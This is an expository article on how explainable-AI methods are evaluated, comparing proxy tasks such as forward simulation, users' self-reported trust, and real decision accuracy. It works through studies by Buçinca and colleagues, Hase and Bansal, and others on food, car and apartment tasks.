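# Proxy tasks and self-reports in the evaluation of explainable AI

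## What explanations are for and how they are tested

Explainable AI (XAI) refers both to methods that show people why an AI model produced an output and to the research field that develops them. Doctors, loan officers and shoppers now make decisions with advice from AI models. The usual hope is that people who see the reasons behind the advice will know when to follow it. Researchers can test whether a particular explanation has that effect in several ways, some much cheaper than others, and it matters a great deal whether the cheap tests give the same answer as the expensive one.

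Not every AI system needs explaining. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal code sorting as an example of a system that works without explanations. Such systems don't need them because either mistakes have minor consequences or long use has given people enough reason to trust the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when designers could not specify everything they wanted from the system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex machine might fail, or reduce fairness to one formula. An explanation then gives people some chance of noticing what the designers left out.

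### One decision and three explanations

Take a buyer looking at an online advertisement for an eleven-year-old hatchback with 160,000 km on the clock, priced at €9,000. An AI system has processed the specifications and the photographs. It estimates the car's value at €7,800 and labels the car overpriced. The buyer has to decide whether that is right. (The hatchback is imaginary, but the task is not: Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice of this sort.)

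A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For the hatchback, it might start from an average price of €10,000, subtract €1,500 for mileage and €900 for age, and add €200 for a full service history. For the photographs, it would be a saliency map, a coloured overlay that is brightest where the image most affected the estimate, perhaps over a rusty wheel arch.

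An example-based explanation shows similar cases instead. The buyer might see four hatchbacks of the same model and age that sold for €7,400 to €8,100.

A rule-like explanation states a condition and a result: IF the car is over ten years old AND has done more than 150,000 km, THEN its value is below €8,000. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay users, points out that such rules also show where the result would change, which helps with "what if" questions.

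Suppose the seller fitted a new engine last year and the AI had no record of it. Each of the three explanations then leaves the buyer with different work to do. The attribution shows that mileage accounts for most of the reduction in the estimate, so the buyer knows which deduction to doubt. The four similar cars help only if the buyer thinks to ask about their engines. The rule shows that mileage matters, but not how much it changed the estimate.

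There is something odd about expecting any of this to help, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the oddity precise. A program computes the explanation from the model's input and output. Write X for the input, Ŷ for the model's prediction, Z for the explanation, and R for the best average result that a perfectly rational decision-maker could get from a given set of information. Then:

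R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing for this ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how inputs relate to the truth, because it contains no information that the other two lacked. A car buyer doesn't have that knowledge, so any benefit of the explanation lies in what it helps a fallible person notice and use. That seems a strong reason to test explanations on people.

### Three levels of evaluation

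Testing on people is slow and costs money, and Doshi-Velez and Kim built their much-cited taxonomy around that fact. It has three levels.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with the intended users on the intended task. If a system is meant to help doctors make diagnoses, doctors test it by making diagnoses. If it gives homework hints, researchers check whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count a shortened or partial version of the task as application-grounded, provided that domain experts still do it. They ask researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones written by humans, which is a demanding baseline.

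**Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay participants can replace experts, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. One such test shows people two explanations and asks which is better. Another is forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In the car case the participant would guess whether the AI will label the hatchback overpriced, whatever the hatchback is really worth. In counterfactual simulation the participant knows the output for one input and predicts what happens after a change: the AI called this car overpriced at 160,000 km, so what would it say at 90,000? (Doshi-Velez and Kim's own version runs the other way and asks what would have to change to get a desired output.)

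In **functional evaluation**, a researcher picks a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features a model uses, and computes it without involving any participants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional evaluation was most appropriate once someone had already validated the property being measured with people. They also wanted the factors that matter in real tasks to determine the design of simplified ones. To find those factors, they imagined a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, with each cell recording how well a method performed on a task. Patterns in the table would suggest which features of a task or a method matter, and simpler experiments could then test those suggestions. They admitted that filling the table would take substantial resources, since every cell needs a study in a real application. Five years later, *Connecting Algorithmic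 Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Doshi-Velez co-authored, still described the design of good simplified tasks as an open question.

Four kinds of measure are in common use, and they fit the taxonomy unevenly.

Computed scores belong to functional evaluation. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) list the usual ones for language tasks. One measures how far the model's performance drops when the words that the explanation highlights are deleted. This checks faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Another counts how many highlighted words match those that human annotators marked, which is closer to a check on plausibility. Schuff and colleagues separate the two properties with a thought experiment in which the explanation stays the same but the model behind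 it is replaced with one that works differently. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful, so no single score can cover both properties.

From here on, "proxy tasks" means substitute tasks that people perform, as in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). These tasks, above all forward simulation, belong to the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim instead used the term for the level without humans.

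Self-reports are users' own ratings of trust, satisfaction, understanding, helpfulness or preference. They do not belong to any one level of the taxonomy, because it classifies studies by who takes part and what they do, and researchers can add a questionnaire to any task that involves people. A hospital study with real radiologists and real scans counts as application-grounded in its setting, even if it records only how much the radiologists liked the display.

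Decision accuracy is the share of real task decisions that a person gets right with the AI's assistance. It is the natural measure for application-grounded work on decision support. A study with the wrong participants or a simplified decision is closer to human-grounded evaluation, though the boundary is debatable. Buçinca and colleagues class their own experiment, in which ordinary adults judged the fat content of meals, as application-grounded because the intended users of such a system need not be experts.

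### What decision accuracy is made of

Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Then:

accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the AI is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong

In a two-way choice such as "overpriced or not", the first accuracy is the share of correct advice that the person ends up agreeing with, and the second is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines the corresponding failures as under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and overreliance, which is accepting incorrect advice. With more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice must also find the right answer.

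The split matters because different behaviour can produce the same total. Suppose the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. One buyer agrees with 90% of its correct verdicts and rejects 40% of its wrong ones, which gives 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5%. Another buyer, who is far better at catching errors, agrees with 80% and rejects 70%, which gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 = 77.5% as well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

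Counting how often people follow the AI doesn't solve the problem either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The user's accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only correct advice.

In the used-car experiment, an explanation made the AI's advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the specifications. They had built the set of cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not those verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Seeing the verdicts agree still made participants follow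 the advice more often, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an unnecessary biopsy counts the same as a missed cancer. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each combination of action and true state separately. Plain accuracy is the special case in which every right answer earns one point and every wrong answer earns none.

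### What a stand-in has to get right

A designer with two candidate explanations mostly wants to know which one to use. A stand-in for decision accuracy (a computed score, a proxy task or a self-report) is useful for that purpose if it ranks the two explanations as decision accuracy would, even if it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

Other fields judge substitute measures by much the same standard. Medical researchers often measure an early sign of recovery because survival takes years to observe, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) requires such a substitute to at least give the correct direction of a treatment's effect. Companies that test changes to their websites also use early metrics because long-term outcomes take time to observe. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for scoring these metrics, calls a metric reliable only if it leads to the same launch decision as the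 long-term outcome in most experiments, tracks the size of the long-term effects, and does both across different groups of users.

Checking whether people who do well on the proxy task also decide well is a different test, and passing it guarantees very little. The numbers below are invented for two explanation designs, with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time. Each row covers half of the users who saw that design.

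| Design and users | Forward simulation score | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weaker half | 60% | 76% | 52% | 70% |
| A, stronger half | 80% | 84% | 68% | 80% |
| B, weaker half | 70% | 80% | 16% | 64% |
| B, stronger half | 90% | 88% | 32% | 74% |

Within each design, users who predict the AI better also decide better, by ten percentage points. When all four groups are pooled, the correlation between simulation and decision accuracy is still positive, at about 0.54. The simulation score therefore gives some information about which users will decide well. But a team that used the average simulation score to choose between designs would pick design B, which scores higher on simulation (80% to 70%) but lower on decision accuracy (69% to 75%).

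The simplest way both can be true is that careful people who know about cars tend to score well on both measures, so the two scores rise together across users whatever the explanation does. Both can also be true even if understanding the AI does improve decisions. Design B might teach buyers how the AI works, which helps them, but also make its verdicts look so certain that they stop checking, which hurts them more. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the general case, in which a treatment raises the substitute and the substitute raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome.

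Even if the conditional accuracies in the table stay fixed, the ranking of the two designs can change as the AI improves. (In practice, people might behave differently with a better AI.) At an error rate of 10%, the two designs tie at 78%. At 5%, design B is ahead, 81% to 79%, because its weakness with wrong advice matters less when wrong advice is rarer. The correct ranking therefore depends on the error rate *e*, while a forward simulation score is the same whether the AI's outputs are true or false.

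An early sign can be very informative about how patients will fare but nearly useless for choosing between treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from breast cancer, where doctors can check at surgery whether earlier drug treatment has cleared the tumour. In data from 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours had cleared relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on clearing tumours explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death.

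Effects on a stand-in can sometimes predict effects on the outcome of interest. Buyse and colleagues also report that, for one type of early breast cancer, treatment effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. This kind of evidence requires many trials that measured both outcomes, and it can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding figure was 98% across ten trials from a period with few follow-up treatments, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Equivalent evidence for explanations would require testing many pairs of designs on both the stand-in and real decisions. A single pair is weak evidence, since a random guess would rank the two designs correctly half the time.

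### When the goal is something other than a decision

Decision accuracy is the right measure only when explanations are meant to improve decisions. This is often the case. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found decision support among the purposes in 50 of 82 papers. But engineers also use explanations to debug models, and auditors use them to look for discrimination or broken rules. For debugging, a sensible measure is how many real faults people find and whether the repaired model works better. For auditing, it is how many real violations people catch and how many false alarms they raise. Forward simulation may be less of a proxy in these settings, since predicting how a model will behave on new inputs can be part of an engineer's job.

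People also want different things from an explanation depending on its purpose. Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate twelve properties of explanations on a five-point scale. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the AI uses, averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. The highest-rated property for decision support was showing the AI's uncertainty, at 4.31. These ratings are opinions about what should help, and nobody in the surveys used an explanation to carry out the tasks.

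Contesting a decision is a different purpose because the person reading the explanation may be the one the decision harmed. Someone refused a loan needs grounds for a challenge, but *Designing for Contestation* (2021) found that few papers had proposed contestation as a goal for explanations. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that whoever provides the explanation could, in theory, shape it to make a challenge less likely. A low number of appeals or a satisfied applicant would therefore not show that the explanation had worked. A better measure is whether wrong refusals are overturned on review while correct ones stand.

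## One experiment that compared all three measures

In 2020 Buçinca and colleagues tested the same two explanation designs with forward simulation, self-reports and real decisions. People who predicted the AI's answers were equally accurate with both designs, but they put more trust in the one that showed similar examples. People who made decisions with the AI's advice put more trust in the other design, even though they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with it. The paper's title says only that proxy tasks and self-reports "can be misleading", and the data support that claim much better for self-reports than for simulation scores.

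### Two explanations of a plate of food

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals, each paired with the yes-or-no question "Is X% or more of the nutrients on this plate fat?", where X was a number. The researchers picked nutrition because most people know something about food and might want an AI's help with it.

The AI was a simulation with planned mistakes. It answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly (75%). Its mistakes came from misreading the photograph, such as taking apples and beets for avocados and bacon, or churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In the prediction experiment, the mistakes came at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone, three in each half of the session, but the meals shown at those questions varied at random.

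The example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call this design "inductive" because the participant reasons from particular cases to a conclusion. The other design listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. They call it "deductive" because, in their view, it gave the participant general rules to apply. That label doesn't fit well, since a list of ingredients isn't much of a rule. A participant who reads that the AI found avocado and bacon still has to know that both are fatty.

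Everyone who received explanations saw both designs, with twelve questions for each, and the researchers balanced the order. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in how much participants knew about food or how much care they took can't explain a difference between the designs.

### Predicting the AI's answers

For the prediction experiment, the researchers recruited 200 adults in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. They dropped 17 because of their answers to commonsense questions such as "What color is the sky?" and analysed the responses of the other 183. Each participant saw the photograph, the explanation and the true fat content of the meal, and then answered "What will the AI decide?" The researchers included the true fat content to measure how well people understood the AI, regardless of their knowledge of nutrition.

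Participants correctly predicted the AI's answer 64% of the time with either design. On the questions that the AI got wrong, they were correct 40% of the time with examples and 41% with ingredients.

These scores are low. A participant who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would have scored 75%, because the AI was right 75% of the time. (Buçinca and colleagues do not report this baseline.) A test on which people do worse than this simple rule may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. The tie is therefore only weak evidence that the two designs were equally informative.

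Participants' opinions of the designs did differ. Trust averaged 3.55 out of 5 with examples and 3.40 with ingredients. Most participants (62%) said they would rather use the AI with examples if they had to judge the fat content of meals themselves, and 61% said the ingredient list took more thinking.

### Making decisions with the AI

The decision experiment used the same meals, but participants gave their own answers about the fat content and were not told the correct ones. The researchers recruited 113 people on the same website and analysed data from 102. Of these, 18 worked with no AI, 19 saw the AI's advice without explanations, and 65 saw advice with explanations.

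People without the AI were right 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Advice alone raised this to 68%, and advice with explanations to 74%. The two explanation designs did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but when the advice was wrong, participants did better with examples (63% correct) than with ingredients (48%). When the advice was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, which was not a significant difference.

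| Measure | Example-based | Ingredient list | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction experiment (183 people)** | | | |
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% | No |
| Predicted the AI correctly when it was wrong | 40% | 41% | No |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | Yes |
| Preferred this design | 62% | 38% | Yes |
| **Decision experiment (65 people)** | | | |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% | No |
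| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% | Yes |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Preferred this design | 37% | 63% | Borderline (p = .05) |

The ratings reversed in the decision experiment, where participants trusted the ingredient list more and 68% called it the more helpful of the two. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with both.

Oddly, people who received wrong advice with examples did better (63% correct) than people who had no AI (46%). This is probably because anyone who spots a mistake in the advice on a yes-or-no question also learns the right answer. A participant who sees plates of fries offered as the match for a plate of churros can reject the advice and be right without knowing anything about fat. The ingredient list revealed the same kind of misreading in words, yet people who saw it did about as well as those without AI. Spotting a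 mistake helps less when there are more options. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a follow-up that shared two researchers with this experiment, participants chose from about ten ingredients, and those who received wrong advice with a simple explanation did far worse than those who received no advice.

### Could these differences be luck?

The evidence that adding explanations to advice helped (74% against 68%) is weaker than it looks. Buçinca and colleagues treated all 2,016 answers from the 84 people with advice as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar because some people know more or try harder. Under the standard correction for grouped data, a correlation of just 0.02 between one person's answers would raise the p-value from .02 to above the usual .05 threshold. The much larger benefit of having advice at all would remain significant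 even if each person's 24 answers were perfectly correlated. *To Trust or to Think* used a statistical model that allows for repeated answers from the same person.

The comparison of the two designs on wrong advice used a better test, which treated the 65 people as 65 cases. But each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice with each design, for a total of 195 answers per design. About 123 of these were correct with examples and about 94 with ingredients. A 95% interval for the gap, estimated from the reported test, runs from roughly 4 to 26 percentage points. People fairly clearly did better with examples, but the difference could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

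On a five-point scale, trust changed by only 0.15 in favour of examples in one experiment and 0.24 in favour of ingredients in the other. But the swing of 0.39 is more than three times its standard error (again derived from the reported tests), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and obtained the same main results "in terms of significance". They report this in one sentence, without sample sizes or averages. The repeat makes it less likely that the results were due to chance, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise, and any flaw in the set-up would affect the repeat too.

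### What the simulation score missed

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from proxy tasks may not predict results from real decisions. The evidence is direct for the ratings people gave during the proxy task. Participants preferred examples in the prediction experiment and ingredients in the decision experiment, so a team's choice of design would have depended on which group it asked.

The case against simulation accuracy is weaker. Neither simulation accuracy nor overall decision accuracy showed a difference between the designs, so the proxy ranked them as decision accuracy would. It missed a difference that appears only in the answers to wrong advice, where the simulation scores were 40% and 41% and the decision scores were 63% and 48%. This matters because much of the reason people want explanations is to help them reject wrong advice. Still, the experiment is evidence only that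 the proxy can miss a difference, which leaves a team undecided, and not that it can reverse one, which would lead the team to the worse design. Buçinca and colleagues describe the contrast in performance as "less pronounced" than the contrast in trust and preference.

Self-reports were a worse guide within the decision experiment, because participants trusted the ingredient list more but were significantly less accurate with it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not clearly favor either kind of explanation, so the ratings did not contradict it. Ratings and accuracy agreed on whether to show explanations at all. People with explanations reported more trust than people with advice alone (3.56 against 3.17), found the AI more helpful (3.78 against 3.26) and said they understood it better (3.84 against 3.67). They also made more correct decisions, if the shaky six-point difference is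 real.

### Other things that changed between the experiments

Something other than the switch from predicting to deciding could have caused the reversal in trust, because the researchers changed several things at once and did not randomly assign people to the two tasks.

Participants received $2 for about seven minutes in the prediction experiment and $5 for about ten minutes in the decision experiment, or roughly $17 and $30 an hour. Neither rate depended on getting answers right, whereas *To Trust or to Think* gave a bonus to the best performer in each batch. People may work harder for $30 an hour, but each participant who received explanations saw both designs at the same rate, so pay could reverse their preference only if it affected their reaction to one design more than the other. Participants also answered the trust question once per design in the prediction experiment, but after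 every four questions in the decision experiment.

The explanations also differed between the two experiments. In the decision experiment, the text above the four similar plates stated whether they had X% or more fat. In the prediction experiment, the researchers left this out because it would have given away the answer. So the people who preferred the examples when predicting had seen slightly different explanations from the people who preferred the ingredients when deciding.

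The most serious difference is probably that participants in the prediction experiment could see the true fat content while they decided how far to trust the AI. If an explanation listed bacon and avocado for a meal with hardly any fat, they could tell that something was wrong. Participants in the decision experiment couldn't check the AI this way, and neither could anyone who needed its advice. Seeing the true fat content might by itself have changed which design looked more trustworthy. Repeating the prediction experiment without it would show whether it did.

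Buçinca and colleagues favor an account based on mental effort, in which people have to study an explanation to make a prediction but can skip it when making a decision. Their study can't confirm this because they list a rating of mental effort only among the measures for the prediction experiment.

### Thinking aloud

A third study was meant to show why people liked one design but did better with the other. Eleven people, mostly graduate students in their twenties, did the decision task in a lab with both designs while saying what they were thinking.

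The lab participants' preferences resembled those from the online experiment that used a different task, rather than the one that used the same task. Eight of the eleven preferred the examples, nine said they trusted the examples more, and ten found them easier to understand. In the online experiment with the same task, 37% had preferred the examples. If the true rate among lab participants were also 37%, the chance that eight or more of the eleven would prefer the examples would be about 2%.

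The participants' comments suggest how they used each design. One participant liked the examples because similar pictures showed that the AI "had data backing it up". Another trusted the ingredient list because they assumed an AI that could identify steak knew more than they did about the fat in it. A third complained that the list made them rely on their own experience to work out what was fatty. One participant often judged the meal before looking at the advice when shown examples, while participants shown ingredients tended to examine the advice and the explanation more closely before they decided.

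Another result conflicted with the online experiment. Many participants said that mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet they accepted wrong advice more often with examples than with ingredients. Some did not notice that the four plates showed a different food, and others thought the match was close enough. Eleven people are too few to overturn the online result, but their behaviour shows that people can believe a design helps them catch mistakes while missing those mistakes.

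Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations, so that they behaved more like people doing the prediction task. Research on thinking aloud only partly supports this. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how measuring people's thinking can change it, describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing thoughts had no effect on performance, but being asked to explain them improved it. The instructions in the food study sound closer to plain voicing. However, the review adds that the effect may depend on the task, and an effect on preferences could differ from one on performance. The lab participants were also probably younger and better educated than a typical online sample, which may be enough to explain their different preferences.

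### How often the AI has to be wrong

People with explanations scored 74%, one point below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* therefore lists the food study among those in which people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. The gap is tiny, but it means there was no complementary performance.

Separating the correct advice from the wrong advice shows why. With examples, participants rejected 22% of the correct advice, which lowered their accuracy by 16.5 points (0.75 × 22), and corrected 63% of the wrong advice, which raised it by 15.75 points (0.25 × 63). With ingredients, they lost 14.25 points and gained 12. Participants caught many of the AI's mistakes, but they lost more accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

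Which design is better therefore depends on the AI's error rate, *e*. Putting the reported averages into the accuracy formula gives:

examples: 0.78 × (1 − *e*) + 0.63 × *e*

ingredients: 0.81 × (1 − *e*) + 0.48 × *e*

The examples gain 0.15 × *e* on wrong advice and lose 0.03 × (1 − *e*) on right advice. The gain exceeds the loss only if *e* is greater than 0.03 / 0.18, meaning that the AI is wrong more than one time in six.

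| AI's error rate | AI alone | With examples | With ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 76.5% | 77.7% |
| 16.7% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 75.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 67.8% |

This calculation uses published averages. Buçinca and colleagues tested only one error rate, and people would probably overrule a 90% accurate AI less often than a 75% accurate one. If the averages did hold, though, a team whose AI was wrong one time in ten would do slightly better with the ingredient list. Users in the decision experiment also trusted that design more, so choosing by their self-reports would have led to the right design.

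The break-even point is also very uncertain. Rounding in the published figures alone could put it anywhere between 11% and 22%. More importantly, the three-point gap on right advice was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval, calculated from the reported test, runs from about 9 points in favour of ingredients to about 3 in favour of examples. The examples are better at every error rate if there is no gap, but only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time if the gap is 9 points.

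The analysis so far counts the two kinds of mistake equally. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it might when the meals are for someone on a strict medical diet, the examples do better once the AI is wrong more than about one time in sixteen.

### Do examples help people catch mistakes elsewhere?

The food study used a simulated AI whose mistakes a layperson could see, so examples might not do as well with a real model. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people advice from trained models. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant saw feature attributions for some cases and, for others, the two most similar cases from the model's training data.

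Participants again did better with examples than with feature attributions. They relied less on wrong advice, and their decisions were better than those of either people or the AI alone. With feature attributions, they did no better than they had without AI help. The AI was wrong on six of the 16 cases each participant saw (37.5%), and such a high error rate favors any design that helps people reject bad advice. All participants thought aloud, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more attentive than usual, and nearly three quarters had graduate degrees.

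Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature-based explanations did better than examples at helping people judge when to rely on the AI. They point out that researchers have used different kinds of examples on different tasks. Their own examples differed greatly from the plates of food. They showed participants two similar cases with both the true answers and the AI's predictions, so a participant could sometimes see that the AI had been wrong about a case much like the current one. In the food study, the text above the four plates always matched the AI's advice, even when that advice was wrong.

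## Tests that ask users to predict the model

In the nutrition experiment's prediction test, participants would have done better by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer. Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a stricter test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

### How a simulation test works

Their forward simulation test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with the correct label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
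2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the first 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The effect of the explanations is the difference between the two rounds of predictions:

effect = accuracy after explanations − accuracy before explanations

In the counterfactual version, the participant sees an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited copy of the input. The participant then predicts the model's output for the edited copy. The second round adds an explanation of the model's original prediction. Hase and Bansal again subtract the first round's accuracy from the second's.

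The design has four safeguards. First, participants never predict the model's output on the inputs that the explanations describe, because an explanation can give the answer away. One popular method, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. Second, the round without explanations measures how well people do from examples and common sense alone.

The third safeguard closes the loophole in the nutrition experiment. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs that the model got right half the time, so someone who always predicts the true answer scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output, so repeating the original prediction also scores 50%. Finally, participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, an explanation that applied to only a few cases would have looked better than it was.

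The design lacks a control group that went through both rounds without seeing explanations. Participants studied the same examples and answered the same questions in both rounds, so some may have improved through practice. Practice probably had little effect here, since several of the explanation methods produced almost no improvement.

### Five methods and two gains

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of a model that classified film-review excerpts as positive or negative. Others predicted the outputs of a model that used tabular (spreadsheet-style) data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000. Ten students came back for a second test with a different method and dataset. After exclusions, 39 user tests and 2,166 responses remained.

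The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each of the five methods. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | What the participant sees | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the most important features near this input | 0.99 | **11.25** | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the prediction rarely changes | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
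| Prototype | The most similar known case | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | **9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the prediction | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only the two results in bold, LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (p = .032), were statistically significant. If none of the methods had any effect, about one of the 20 comparisons would still be significant by chance. The comparisons also overlap, because each response counts once by dataset and once by test type. Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for even ten comparisons, which would require a p-value below .005.

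The estimates are also very imprecise. LIME's gain of 11.25 points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 20, and each combination of method and dataset had about four user tests. The study therefore can't show that the other methods failed, and Hase and Bansal say some of them may help.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help users predict the model's output, as one film review shows. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. After software changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the model classified the review as negative. Anchor's rule for the original prediction consisted of the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the changed review and gave participants no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after participants had seen an explanation.

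Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system reached its prediction. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Both ranges include zero, but ratings would be quite useful if the true value were near the upper end. At five points per step, predictions made with an explanation rated 6 would be about 15 points more accurate than those made with one rated 3. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

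Their analysis compares individual ratings with individual answers, but a designer wants to know which method to choose. The average ratings are an inconsistent guide to that choice. On tabular data, LIME had both the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain. Composite was rated nearly as high (5.10), but its gain was 0.33 points. On film reviews, LIME again had the highest rating (4.78), but its gain was less than one point.

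### Is prediction too hard a test?

Some of the weak results may come from the test itself. Participants in the forward test could not look back at the examples while making predictions, and some told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that predicting a model's output is difficult for anyone who has seen only a few examples. A person might learn that certain words push the output in one direction but be unable to work out the combined effect of all the words in a text.

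To test for this partial knowledge, Arora and colleagues used models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants first guessed the model's output, then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing the opinion it expressed. They could see the model's response to each edit immediately. During training, some participants also saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model. Nobody saw highlights in the test phase, so the test measured what people had learned.

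No explanation clearly improved people's predictions of the model. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, people who had seen the weights were right 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for people who hadn't. But their edits reduced the model's confidence by more, an average of 8.9 points compared with 5.9. For BERT, a more complex language model, the standard explanations didn't help people edit, but a list of influential words from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT did.

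People who had seen the simple model's weights flipped its output in 16% of test reviews, a modest improvement on 15% without them. But if people can learn something about a model that a prediction test doesn't detect, a null result on such a test is weak evidence that an explanation taught them nothing.

### Predicting and pricing the same apartments

Neither of these studies asked participants to make a real decision with the model's help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had the same people predict a model's output and make decisions with its help, on the same cases. The nutrition experiment used separate groups for the two tasks.

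In the first experiment, 1,250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. About 250 worked without a model. The others had help from a linear model, which adds a fixed dollar amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Those with a model saw either the dollar amounts (a "clear" model) or only the final prediction (a "black box").

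All participants could see all eight features of each apartment. For nearly all test apartments, the researchers made sure that the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how much of the model people saw, not from better or worse advice.

Participants practised on ten apartments, with the real sale prices as feedback, and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This gave the researchers three measures:

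simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own price estimate|

price error = |actual price − participant's own price estimate|

Price error plays the role of decision accuracy when the answer is a number. Deviation measures how closely people follow the model.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing their model's predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, and their own price estimates were no better. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

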